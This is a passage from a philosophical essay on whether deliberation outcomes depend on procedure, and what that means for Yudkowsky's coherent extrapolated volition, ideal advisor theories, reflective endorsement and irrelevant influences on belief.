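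To find out how much the method matters, researchers would have to put the same question to comparable samples under at least two of the ten procedures and compare the resulting rules. No published study seems to have done this.

The closest study is *Beyond Preferences* (2026), which compares two methods of deriving a written set of principles for a model, GCAI and ICAI. People strongly preferred the GCAI principles. Models that followed the two sets scored about the same on standard tests, but the GCAI model put much more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination. This shows that the way researchers turn human input into rules can affect how a model behaves. It does not show whether two comparable groups would write different rules if one voted on proposals individually, as on Polis, and the other discussed them first. Researchers could test this by randomly dividing a single sample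 of about 1,000 people between the two procedures, with those assigned to discussion split into several separate groups.

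## What procedure-sensitivity implies for extrapolated volition

When a company asks a thousand people to propose rules for a chatbot, it learns what they think now, or at most after some discussion. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that an AI far more capable than any human should act on what humanity would want if people had learned, thought and matured much more than they could at any real event. The results of real discussions sometimes depend on how the discussion goes. If the same is true of this imagined development, designers who choose one version of it also choose some of its conclusions.

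### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts with the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is to take box A, from his volition, which is to take box B because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

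In harder cases, an AI needs an idealization procedure, which starts from a model of Fred's actual mind and works out what he would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky calls this a "dynamic". His own version makes four main changes:

- People know more. This is all Fred needs in order to switch boxes.
- They think faster, or better. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week's thought.
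- They are more the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him, so killing Steve is not part of his volition.
- They have grown up farther together. The AI should not work out what each person would become alone in a padded cell. It should also extrapolate how people would influence one another.

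Under extrapolated volition, the AI acts only where the results of extrapolation converge and people's wishes support each other. People's wishes about how their volition should be extrapolated also count.

Evidence about groups bears on extrapolated volition because the proposal imagines people growing up together, so something has to determine who talks to whom, in what order and for how long. Choosing which social forces to include is also a choice of procedure. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include those that make people nicer, and thinks it might leave out others, such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show.

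Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolated volition can be a poor guide, though he admits the list is makeshift. Spread is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to Fred as he is now. At a short distance, he would readily agree once it was explained. At a medium distance, he would need a long education before it seemed obvious, and at a long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

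Humanity's volition is coherent on a question if many people's volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and there is no strong disagreement. A strong, clear wish of 10 percent of humanity might cancel out a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent, so coherence is not a simple majority vote. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, gives the example that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might never agree on the best pizza topping.

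Yudkowsky accepts that humanity might want nothing in this sense, in which case the AI should stop safely and not force an answer. But he expects less disagreement than there is now, because many disputes rest on factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. He also thinks kind wishes add up while hostile ones cancel out. Enemies in a conflict want opposite things, for example, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well.

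Spread does not fully capture procedure-sensitivity. In Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's model, the view a group settles on depends on who speaks first. An AI that imagined the members speaking in a random order would find a lot of spread. If its designers had fixed one order, it would find none, even though the answer would depend just as much on the order. An AI can detect procedure-sensitivity only if it tries more than one procedure.

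### Ideal advisers

Philosophers had long used a similar idea to say what is good for a single person. Rosati (1995) calls these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts and finds versions in Henry Sidgwick, Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. Roughly, they hold that something is good for you if a fully informed and perfectly rational version of you would want it for you as you are now. The phrase "as you are now" is needed because the two versions of you have different needs. In an example from the forum LessWrong, by crazy88 and a co-author, someone who wants to see a movie should look up when it starts. Her fully informed counterpart already knows the time and doesn't want to look it up, but would advise her to.

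Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of these theories to the intuitions that a person's good must be connected to what could move her and that her motivations improve when she understands the facts. The difficulty lies in how the adviser comes to understand those facts.

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer in Los Angeles. Brandt recommends that the professor ask whether he would prefer the new job after going over the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly. Velleman objects that the professor can represent the same facts in many ways, and that each may move him differently. He could picture himself on a beach in January or read a table of monthly temperatures. Both are accurate, and neither is obviously the way a fully informed person would think about the weather.

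The order of experiences raises a similar problem. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a first kiss. An adviser who is supposed to know what every possible first kiss would be like can't find out by trying them all, because only one of them would be her first. The same could hold for whole lives. Someone who has spent forty years as a monk would not experience life as a sailor the way she would have at twenty, and if she had gone to sea first, the monastery would have seemed different too.

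One way around this is to let the adviser live each life, forget it, live the next, and get all the memories back at the end. But as crazy88 and a co-author explain, suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it, and the adviser would judge each life from a viewpoint shaped by all the others. Sobel also suspects a deeper problem. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, he argues that the limitations these theories idealize away help shape our capacity to value things at all.

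*Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument by the writer Gwern, objects that the argument requires an adviser who never makes a mistake. We don't ask that of any other judge, and an adviser who was usually right would still be useful. The LessWrong post makes the related point that Yudkowsky's proposal is meant to help an AI find out what people value, not to define value, and a method of finding out can tolerate some error.

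This is a good reply to the complaint that no adviser could know everything. It is less helpful when the verdict depends on the order in which an adviser experiences the lives, because calling a verdict an error assumes that there is a correct one. If the adviser who was a monk first prefers the monastery and the one who was a sailor first prefers the sea, we need some other way of comparing the two lives to say which of them is mistaken. A reader of Gwern's outline suggests that in such cases neither life is better.

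The LessWrong post proposes a parliament instead. The AI would simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times in her life and along different paths, and let some of them vote and trade with each other. This at least gives the different paths equal standing. But somebody has to allocate the seats, and if most paths would drive the person insane, choosing members at random would fill most of the parliament with insane versions of her. The parliament also needs a voting rule, and different rules can pick different winners from the same preferences, as with the three draft statements for the Habermas Machine.

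### An argument that there is no single answer

The objections to ideal advisers and the experiments on groups can be combined into one argument:

1. Extrapolated volition is what people would want after some idealized process.
2. Actual deliberation is sensitive to arbitrary features of the procedure.
3. On some questions, part of this sensitivity would survive idealization.
4. Nothing independent of the values at issue picks out one procedure as the right one.

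So, on some questions, extrapolated volition has no single answer.

Let $V(p, q)$ be the answer that people would give to question $q$ after idealized procedure $p$, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of procedures that we have no independent reason to reject. Extrapolated volition has a single answer to $q$ if $V(p, q)$ is the same for every $p$ in $\mathcal{A}$. The argument succeeds only if two procedures in $\mathcal{A}$ give different answers. We can ignore the answer from a procedure that involves bribing the participants, for example, because we have an independent reason to reject that procedure.

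If idealized deliberation is sensitive to procedure and nothing picks out the right procedure, the conclusion follows whatever happens in real groups. The experiments still matter because they are some of the only evidence about what idealized deliberation would be like.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who finds idealization attractive but doubts that it can settle what we should value, considers a robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" into the part of its software that holds its goals. We could learn what this robot values by reading that part, without any idealization. People have no such part, only a jumble of desires, habits, principles and beliefs that some process has to make consistent. If that's right, it's hard to see how extrapolated volition could avoid depending on a process.

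### How much real groups establish

The evidence that arbitrary features affect real deliberation is uneven. Several changes of procedure in the American polls made no detectable difference, nor did the order of topics in New Haven. The rules of discussion had only a small effect in Finland. The opening instructions in Geneva seemed to matter more, but that experiment had few groups. The clearest demonstration came from an experiment in which the political parties swapped sides from one online "world" to another, but its participants exchanged no arguments.

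Some of these effects would disappear if people knew more. A group that missed an important argument because time ran out would eventually hear it, and one that was wrong about the cost of prison would learn the actual cost. Other effects might be reactions to a moderator's authority, which people would try to discount if they understood how it was influencing them.

A small shift in opinion also changes a verdict only when opinion is already close to the dividing line. If 90 percent of people oppose slavery under one set of rules and 87 percent under another, the difference hardly matters. Questions of degree are more sensitive to procedure. An extrapolated volition, like Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups, could clearly favor a minimum income but give no definite answer about how high it should be.

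This evidence is compatible with the argument, which requires only that procedure matter on some questions. But it counts against the stronger claim that idealized humanity could end up valuing almost anything, because the real groups that read the same material and talked under decent conditions usually ended up with fairly similar views.

### Whether unlimited reflection removes the differences

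There is a good case that idealization would reduce the effects of procedure. In New Haven, most of the gap between groups that discussed the topics in different orders closed once everyone had discussed revenue sharing. Idealized people could go much further. They would hear every argument, have no time limit, and know the research on speaking order and moderators. Someone who suspected that the first speaker had swayed her could start again with a different first speaker and compare the results.

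On the other hand, early steps can change how people respond to later ones. In Carlsmith's example, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics, likes cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency in Delaware. You move there with her, read Seneca and make friends with libertarians. If you had met someone else, you would have read other books and found other arguments persuasive. Eventually hearing every argument may not undo this, because by then you judge them differently. Yudkowsky similarly argues that being unsure what kind of person to be can affect millions of later decisions.

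A small calculation shows why the two possibilities are so hard to tell apart. Suppose two procedures leave a group 5 points apart on a scale of 100, and each further round of reflection multiplies the gap by $k$:

$$g_n = 5k^n$$

| | After 1 more round | After 10 more rounds |
|---|---|---|
| $k = 0.8$ | 4 points | 0.5 points |
| $k = 1$ | 5 points | 5 points |
| $k = 1.2$ | 6 points | 31 points |

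After one round, the gap is 4, 5 or 6 points, differences too small for an experiment the size of the one in Geneva to distinguish. After ten rounds, it has nearly vanished in one case and covers almost a third of the scale in another. Discussions of 75 minutes therefore cannot show whether order effects would fade or grow over a long period of reflection. The real value of $k$ could also differ between questions, or change as people deliberated.

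The limited evidence from longer-running processes is mixed. In the experiments that Gelastopoulos and colleagues reanalyzed, early leads lasted or faded depending on how strongly people favored the side already ahead. Idealized people might care less about which side was ahead, but "grown up farther together" means they would still influence each other.

List's theorem is more general because it doesn't depend on psychology and applies even to groups of perfectly rational people. When earlier decisions bind later ones, unlimited time would help only if people used it to reopen old decisions.

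New facts may not resolve conflicts between values either. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical mistakes but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether idealization includes reading it. The change looks more like brainwashing to her beforehand, but once she had read the novel she would think it had helped her see more clearly. Its effect may also depend on when she reads it. If she reads it early, she may spend the rest of her reflection as an egoist, but it may not move her after a thousand years of thinking about other people's interests.

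William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are also cautious about convergence in *Better Futures*, a 2025 series of essays from the research organization Forethought. They doubt that most people would come to share the correct moral view and act on it, even given time to reflect, and they ask how much trade and compromise could achieve among people who still disagree. Their question is slightly different from that of procedure-sensitivity. Two people might end up with different values however they reflected, in which case each has a definite volition and the two conflict. Procedure-sensitivity is the further possibility that one person, or humanity as a whole, could end up with either set of values, depending on how they reflected.

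Unlimited reflection would probably remove most of the differences that come from missing facts and arguments, but it may well leave or enlarge some that come from the order in which people form their values. Nobody knows how many questions the second kind of difference affects.

### Whether anything picks out the right procedure

If idealized procedures did disagree, we could get a single answer by showing that one of them was best. Carlsmith goes through the main candidates, starting with full information, which seems neutral because it rules out factual mistakes. But a being who knew everything would need a mind quite unlike ours. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with tiny flowing mirrors that compute something no human can understand, while the ordinary Joe would rather have happy puppies. It isn't obvious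 that the ordinary Joe should defer to galaxy Joe, and there may be many galaxy Joes, who learned things in different orders and want different worlds.

Even people who know every fact have to weigh their principles against their intuitions about particular cases. Scientists can justify preferring simple theories by pointing out that simple theories have often turned out to be true. Ethics has no similar record to check unless there are moral facts, so a rule about how much weight to give simplicity is already partly a choice of values.

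People's own views about how to reflect can't easily settle which procedure to use, because people disagree about how to reflect and many are torn themselves. Yudkowsky's proposal relies on these views to some extent, since it extrapolates people as they wish to be extrapolated. Carlsmith compares relying on them to telling a group that is divided over voting rules to vote on the matter using the best one. Asking what people would think about procedures after idealization doesn't help, because that requires choosing a way to idealize them first, and people may approve of a procedure only because of what it did to them. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the programmers have to supply the first version of the procedure, and that different starting points might lead to different end points, each best by its own standards.

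We also have to decide how much deliberation is enough. Suppose we define a person's values as what ten copies of her would conclude after a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step. A hundred copies and a billion years would seem better, and for any process we name, we can describe a more careful one. This does no harm if the conclusions eventually stop changing, but if they keep changing, any stopping point is arbitrary.

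Some standards for judging a procedure seem independent of the values at issue. Sobel argues that the point of idealizing is to give people an accurate idea of what their options would be like. He compares idealizing to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The experimenters would cleanse her palate between flavors and vary the order, in case leftover toothpaste affects the first taste. They can design the test without knowing or caring which flavor she will prefer. In the same way, we can reject a procedure in which people are exhausted, lied to or too frightened to speak, whatever we think about prisons or animals.

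The ice cream test also suggests running every speaking order and treating them all equally, if nothing favors one over another. Ten speakers have 3,628,800 possible orders, and a simulation could sample from them. This solution requires a definite list of alternatives with no differences that matter. There is no comparable list of ways to conduct a discussion, and it isn't obvious how many of them should begin with people stating positions. Varying the order also works well for ice cream because trying a flavor doesn't turn someone into a different person. It may work less well for experiences that could, such as spending a few decades in a monastery.

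Standards like these can shrink the set of acceptable procedures a good deal. Nothing in Carlsmith's survey or Sobel's reply shrinks it to one.

A moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts independent of what anybody wants, can reject this whole way of looking for the best procedure and say that the best one is whichever most reliably leads people to the moral truth. In the philosopher David Enoch's analogy, checking a watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time for the watch to show. If the time were by definition whatever your watch showed, a dying battery couldn't make the watch wrong.

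If she is right, some procedures are better than others for reasons independent of people's values, and when two procedures give different answers about slavery, at least one answer is wrong. She still has to find out which, and could do so by testing the procedures on questions with known answers. Xu and colleagues did this with groups of language models and found that the groups were slightly more accurate if the stronger model spoke first. But a procedure that works for exam questions may not work for ethics.

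Part of the argument also holds if moral realism is true. Even with one moral truth, what humanity would want could still depend on how it reflected, because some fair procedures might lead people away from that truth. The realist would then have reason to care less about extrapolated volition, since an AI that followed it could act wrongly with everyone's idealized approval.

### Four procedures and three questions

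One common response is to act only on conclusions that many procedures lead to. The made-up figures below illustrate this with the percentage of people who would privately say yes to each proposal after an extremely long, fully informed deliberation under each of four procedures. In the first, everyone states a position at the start. In the second, people give reasons on both sides before taking positions. In the third, they reflect alone before they meet. In the fourth, they keep talking until everyone agrees on a joint statement.

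| Proposal | Positions first | Reasons first | Alone first | Joint statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a disease that kills millions of children | 98 | 99 | 97 | 99 |
| End the farming of animals for food | 74 | 81 | 66 | 44 |
| Let parents choose their children's personalities | 42 | 63 | 55 | 38 |

If the AI requires a majority under all four procedures, it stops the disease and does nothing about the rest. If its designers drop the joint statement because they think it gives stubborn people too much influence, ending animal farming has a majority under every remaining procedure. If they also drop "positions first", because people cling to what they have said in public, letting parents choose personalities passes too.

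Other designers could rule out different procedures on equally reasonable grounds and get the opposite result. They might reject "alone first" because Yudkowsky warns against extrapolating people in padded cells, and "reasons first" because it makes weak arguments seem stronger than they are. That leaves the two procedures under which most people oppose letting parents choose.

There are 15 sets of procedures we could admit, each containing at least one of the four. The disease proposal passes under all 15. Ending animal farming passes under 7, fails under 1, and gets mixed results in the other 7. The proposal about children passes under 3, fails under 3, and gets mixed results in 9. So the answer on disease is robust, the answer on animal farming depends mainly on whether one disputed procedure counts, and the question about children may well have no answer.

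A test that requires complete agreement among procedures needs good reasons for admitting each one, because adding a procedure can shorten the list of settled questions but never lengthen it. Yudkowsky jokes about a "dynamic" that imagines Fred as a potted plant and reads his wishes from the waving leaves. Admitting that one would leave hardly any questions settled, and someone who wanted the AI to do nothing could get that result by insisting on enough silly procedures.

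Averaging avoids this problem, but the result then depends on how the procedures are counted. Across the four procedures, support for letting parents choose averages 49.5 percent, so the proposal narrowly fails. Adding a written version of "reasons first" that also produces 63 percent support would raise the average to 52.2 percent, and the proposal would pass even though nobody had changed her mind. It isn't clear whether the two versions should count as one procedure or two.

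### What to do when procedures disagree

Yudkowsky suggests that if the first attempt finds no coherent volition, the AI could try a small number of alternatives until one gives a coherent answer. It could vary how far it extrapolates and use one of two orders of evaluation, but it could not search through every possible order. This limit makes it harder for the designers to choose a result they like, but the method tests only whether people agree under one procedure, not whether different procedures lead to the same values. In the DeGroot example, each of the three rooms reached full agreement, but on a different value, so an AI searching for coherence would stop at whichever room it tried first.

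He also considers letting a "Last Judge" see the outcome and decide whether to turn the whole thing off. That could prevent a disaster, but a judge who saw one acceptable future could not know that a different procedure would have led to another unless the AI showed her both.

A second approach is to let uncertainty weaken the case for action. Yudkowsky proposes that spread, muddle and distance should count more heavily against doing something than against preventing it. If there were an 80 percent chance that people today, extrapolated unimaginably far, would treasure cheesecake for reasons they can't now understand, the AI should not fill their lives with cheesecake, though it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He later thought that such rules might not belong in the AI's starting design, because they could make it too hard to improve on the programmers'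 first attempt. One could extend the approach to procedures, so that an AI would need wide agreement among the results of different procedures before it imposed anything, and much less before it gave a warning.

This works best when doing nothing is a fairly harmless default. With animal farming, it isn't obvious which option is more cautious. Ending it would be a drastic intervention in people's lives, but for anyone who thinks the animals' suffering matters, allowing it to continue is also drastic. If the designers classify a ban as "doing something", farming continues whenever the procedures disagree, whereas a ban classified as preventing harm needs much less support.

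Yudkowsky would also have the AI keep options open where humanity's course is unpredictable. That is sensible if people can decide later with little harm. Many questions, such as which pizza topping to choose, may not need a common answer, and people who disagree can often trade or live apart. Other decisions can't wait, or affect everyone whichever way they go. For example, the AI must first decide whose volitions to count, and leaving out chimpanzees or future people may shape every later decision. Yudkowsky would start with the people alive today and let their volition decide whether to include chimpanzees, so the answer would depend on the starting group.

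If no procedure is correct, people could choose one. Carlsmith ends up close to this view for individuals. He would consult his imagined, better-informed selves as advisers, but he thinks he would still have to decide which ones to follow. The choice is harder for a society because making it also requires a procedure. Still, people who can't agree about animal farming may agree that everyone should get a chance to speak and that nobody should be lied to. They could commit to a procedure before anyone knows what it will recommend. The losers would then have a reason to accept the result, much as voters accept an election they have lost. Their reason would be that the procedure was fair, not that the AI had found out what they really wanted.

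## Whether people can endorse values that a different procedure would have changed

Voters who lose a fair election can accept the result without agreeing with it. Reflectively endorsing a value is more demanding, because a person must hold the value and be willing to keep it after considering where it came from. If a different instruction at the start of deliberation would have led her to the opposite value, it is less clear how much weight her endorsement should carry.

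Imagine two groups of fifteen residents in which each member of one has a twin in the other with the same opinions, temperament and knowledge. Both groups read the same booklet and discuss whether people who commit serious crimes deserve to suffer, even if their suffering deters nobody and makes nobody safer. In Marta's group, everyone states a position at the start. In her twin Julia's group, people give reasons on both sides before anyone takes a position. Marta's group concludes that offenders do deserve to suffer, and Julia's concludes that they don't. A month later, when both women still hold their groups' views and are glad to, a researcher tells each of them about the other.

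### Three grades of endorsement

Marta can approve of her value with more or less knowledge about it:

| Grade | What Marta knows when she approves |
|---|---|
| Simple endorsement | The value and the reasons she sees for it |
| Historical endorsement | Also how she came to hold it, including the opening rule |
| Comparative endorsement | Also that an equally acceptable procedure would have given her the opposite value |

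She might approve of the value until she learns that she adopted it to please the moderator. Or she might accept how she came to hold it and lose confidence in the value only when she hears about Julia.

Simple endorsement is weak evidence because Marta judges the discussion by the values it gave her. Carlsmith makes this point about idealization procedures. If a process leaves someone caring about one thing above all, she will probably approve of the process for teaching her to care about it. Someone who brainwashed a person into maximizing paperclips could also make her regard the brainwashing as the moment she learned what matters. Many procedures, good and bad, are self-ratifying in this sense, meaning that people approve of them once they have been through them.

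Some cases are harder to judge than brainwashing. Carlsmith imagines a machine that produces bliss through the same reward signals in the brain as travel or romantic love. People who spend time in it regularly come to see that time as the highest good. Someone who cares more about other things can predict that she would agree with them afterward, but that doesn't give her much reason to go in. She can't simply dismiss their opinion either, because they know what the experience is like and she doesn't.

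Historical endorsement is harder to produce, but a thorough enough manipulator could produce it too. The philosopher Robert Young proposed that people are autonomous if they still approve of a desire after learning where it came from. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman objects that severe conditioning could control a person's approval even after she learns about the conditioning. He adds that consistency does not rule out such control, because someone could condition a person into a whole life of coherent values.

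Marta's discussion doesn't look much like conditioning. One possible difference is that a brainwasher could have convinced her of anything, and Carlsmith considers whether that is what makes such influence suspect. But people also come to love whichever town or family they grow up in, and few would love theirs less on realizing this. Unlike love of a town, though, Marta's view about punishment could be false, and if Julia is right instead, Marta wants courts to make people suffer who don't deserve it.

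The researcher could set a stricter test by asking for approval before the discussion. Few people would agree in advance to be brainwashed, but both twins might have accepted either opening rule as a fair way to start. Requiring advance approval therefore rules out some bad procedures but gives no basis for choosing between the two opening rules.

### Would Marta have resisted?

Christman's account of autonomy concerns how a value developed. Its main condition, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), is that a person is autonomous relative to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. Christman does not require that she chose the desire, but does require that her self-reflection was uninhibited, minimally rational and free of self-deception.

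Suppose the researcher shows Marta a recording of her discussion. She sees herself announce a position, hear objections and look for answers, and nothing in the recording makes her wish she had stopped the process. Julia watches her own recording and feels the same. Both pass Christman's test, although they hold opposite values. The test concerns whether a value is a person's own, so both can pass even when at least one of them is mistaken.

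The twins could also get different results on the test. Marta might notice that she stopped listening once she had spoken, because backing down would have embarrassed her. If she would have resisted that, her value fails the test, while Julia's may still pass. Julia might find a different fault in her own recording, since there were hints in the Geneva experiment of a trade-off between openness to changing one's mind and the quality of the arguments.

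The 1991 wording of the condition covers only the process that actually took place. *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) sets out Christman's later version, which comes closer to comparative endorsement. This version requires that a person could reflect on a value "over a variety of conditions", knowing its history, without feeling alienated from it. Being alienated means feeling and judging that the value can't belong in an acceptable story of her life. An adequate history of Marta's value would arguably include the fact that the opening rule made the difference.

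It is unclear how much discomfort counts as alienation. Quante objects that Christman sometimes seems to mean any failure to embrace a value fully, and sometimes a conflict so deep that the person can't present a settled sense of herself to others. Hearing about Julia might trouble Marta but would hardly cause a conflict that deep, so she easily passes Christman's test if only deep alienation matters. If mild unease is enough to fail the test, many ordinary values fail it.

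Reflecting on whether to endorse a value also has to follow some procedure. Marta might object to her own discussion if she watches Julia's recording first, but not if she watches her own first. In a note in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) concedes that "irrelevant and accidental factors" could affect what a person would think in the hypothetical situation. He also observes that someone may love playing the piano and hate the methods of the teacher who taught her. Marta could likewise dislike the opening rule but keep the value, if she now has reasons for the value that don't depend on the rule.

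### When the origin of a belief is a reason to doubt it

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard. He later realized that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while Harvard-trained ones tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. The distinction is roughly the idea that some statements are true by meaning alone and others because of how the world is. Cohen concluded that, in some sense, he accepted it because he had gone to Oxford, which disturbed him.

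Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines an irrelevant influence as a factor that has affected someone's belief but doesn't bear on whether it is true. She argues that discovering such an influence is a reason to doubt the belief only if the discovery is evidence of error. Nearly everyone's beliefs have irrelevant influences in their history, so finding one can't always be a reason to give up a belief. But sometimes it is a reason for doubt. For example, a person who learns that she thinks Portland is the capital of Maine because a hypnotist told her so should start to doubt it.

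The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people with good reasons for a belief could consider it luck that their upbringing had steered them toward it. Vavova replies that, on this view, people could ignore even proof that they had been hypnotized into a belief, because the proof concerns how they formed the belief and not what the belief is about.

Others argue that the same evidence can support more than one rational opinion. One scientist may care more about simplicity and another about explanatory power, and both may be reasonable. Marta and Julia could both be rational in this way. But a rational belief can still be false, and an irrelevant influence may have led someone to break her own standards. If Marta thinks that people should answer objections before making up their minds, and the recording shows that she didn't, she has reason by her own standards to doubt her conclusion.

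How far her confidence should fall depends partly on how often the two procedures disagree. Suppose that questions like this one have a right answer, yes or no, and that the procedures give opposite answers on a share $d$ of them. Whenever they disagree, exactly one is right, so the average accuracy of the two procedures is at most

$$1 - \frac{d}{2}$$

If the two procedures disagree on 40 percent of questions, their average accuracy is at most 80 percent, even if they are always right when they agree. If they disagree on 2 percent, it could be as high as 99 percent. So occasional reversals aren't a reason to distrust deliberation in general. But that doesn't help Marta on a question where she knows the procedures disagree. Unless she has reason to think her procedure was more reliable or her arguments are better, the chance that she is right is about one half.

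Her procedure's answer about punishment can't be that reason, because Julia could cite her own procedure's answer in the same way. If there is no truth about what offenders deserve, neither twin can be mistaken about that, though either may still have violated her own standards.

Roger White argues that such discoveries are troubling only because they reveal disagreement, and Vavova disputes this. A small change to the example supports her. Suppose Julia's group never met, but the researcher can reliably tell Marta what it would have concluded. Nobody actually disagrees with Marta, but she has learned nearly as much about how her view depended on the opening rule.

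*On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi, 2023) describes "gray cases", in which such a discovery worries people but doesn't justify them in giving up the belief. It argues that the discovery can still give them a practical reason to do something. For Marta, the obvious step is to talk to Julia. If they compare arguments and Marta remains convinced, she has at least dealt with the arguments that persuaded her twin. But she may still have found them weaker because she heard them second.

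### Order effects among professional philosophers

Marta and Julia have thought about punishment for a day, but people who have studied moral questions for years might be less affected by the order of the questions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested this with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

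Participants judged versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone acts. In the switch version, that person can divert the boxcar onto a track where it will kill one. In the push version, she can push a hiker into its path, and in the drop version, she can drop someone into its path through a trapdoor. Each participant rated the switch version and one of the other two, in random order. The table shows how many rated their two versions as equally good or bad.

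| Participants | Switch version first | Switch version second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who saw push | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who saw drop | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specializing in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The shift was larger among the ethics specialists than among other philosophers, though the difference could be due to chance. Order mattered because opinions about the switch version changed easily. People who had just condemned pushing the hiker judged flipping the switch more harshly.

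Wording had an even larger effect. In one of two similar scenarios, participants chose between saving 200 of 800 people for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. When the options were worded in terms of deaths, 79 percent of philosophers took the gamble, compared with 32 percent when the options were worded in terms of people saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83 and 43 percent.

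Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but order and wording affected them just as much. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these issues or already had a stable opinion about them.

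Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, report similar results from a later study of five kinds of framing. Across all the scenarios, framing affected both moral philosophers and laypeople, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. In a case about a shark, laypeople were clearly swayed by whether the question mentioned the swimmers who would be saved or the fisherman who would be killed, while philosophers were not. But the philosophers' apparent advantage is doubtful after allowing for the number of comparisons in the study.

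This is good evidence that neither training nor a minute's thought protects people from order effects. It is weaker evidence about long reflection or settled values. Judgments about single cases may also change more easily than principles. In an earlier study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the cases also affected which principles philosophers endorsed afterward. Depending on the order, 62 or 46 percent endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. In the later study, the figures were 59 and 62 percent, a difference consistent with chance.

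### When a fair procedure makes its outcome right

On another view, Julia's result need not trouble Marta at all. Rawls distinguished several ways in which a procedure can relate to a just outcome. A criminal trial aims to convict all and only the guilty. That standard is independent of the trial, so even a fair trial can get it wrong. In a series of fair bets, by contrast, any distribution of money that results is fair if everyone joined freely and nobody cheated, and no independent standard could show that somebody else should have won. Rawls called this pure procedural justice.

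A gambler who wins doesn't have to give the money back if she learns that a different shuffle would have made her lose. Rawls stressed that people must actually carry out the procedure, because there is no other way to tell which outcome is just. What would have happened in another game is irrelevant. Likewise, if Marta's group had to choose a sentencing policy for its town and did so fairly, Julia's group could have fairly chosen a different one without casting doubt on Marta's.

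The same idea has some force for personal values. Everyone's values come from a series of conversations, books and accidents, and almost anyone's could have been different. If a value were someone's own only when every acceptable procedure would have led her to it, people might own very few of their values. A defender of this idea could say that owning a value can only mean having reflected on it honestly under fair conditions.

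Appealing to a fair procedure works well when a group has to settle a question that may have several acceptable answers, such as how high to set a minimum income. It works less well for Marta's belief that offenders deserve to suffer. The gambler can say that the money is hers because she won it fairly, while accepting that it would have been someone else's had the cards fallen differently. Marta can't comfortably say that offenders deserve to suffer because her group discussed the matter fairly, and that they wouldn't have deserved it had the moderator opened the meeting differently. A fair procedure can give her town a reason to enforce a policy, but not a reason to think offenders deserve to suffer.

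According to Neblo, theories of deliberation imply that people will move toward their group's decision because they think the process made it legitimate, even if they privately disagree. Someone who did this would have had the same reason to move toward the opposite decision if the group had made it. She could easily give her decision comparative endorsement, but she would be endorsing the group's right to decide rather than the value it decided on.

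The philosopher David Estlund argues that fairness alone can't explain why deliberation has authority, since flipping a coin is fair too. On his account, democratic procedures have authority partly because they tend to reach better decisions than chance would, a claim that all reasonable people could accept. So a decision can be wrong and still binding. The twins' towns could each be bound by their own group's policy, while both women treat the disagreement as evidence that one of the groups made a mistake.

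For Jürgen Habermas, a moral norm's validity depends on whether everyone affected could accept it in a discussion settled only by the better argument. Real discussions only approximate this, so their results remain open to challenge. If the twins' groups reached opposite norms, a follower of Habermas would want to know whether something other than argument had influenced one of them, and would probably want the discussion to continue. Habermas leaves more room for difference on questions about how a person or community wants to live.

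### Whether people know what changed their minds

For Habermas, it matters what changed people's minds. Neblo argues that opinions improve only when they change through something like the exchange of reasons. If he is right, showing that deliberation changes opinions is not enough to justify holding more of it.

To see whether opinions do change in this way, Neblo studied 270 students in 54 groups of five, who discussed affirmative action, gay people in the military, and the flat tax without a moderator. The students gave their opinions privately about five weeks before and five weeks after the discussions. On affirmative action, 78 percent of groups chose an option other than their median member's original answer. Judging from the recordings, one reason may be that opponents usually began by attacking quotas, and other members could easily show that the milder options didn't involve any.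 If Marta had changed her mind for a reason like that, she could learn how she came to her view and still be quite happy with it.

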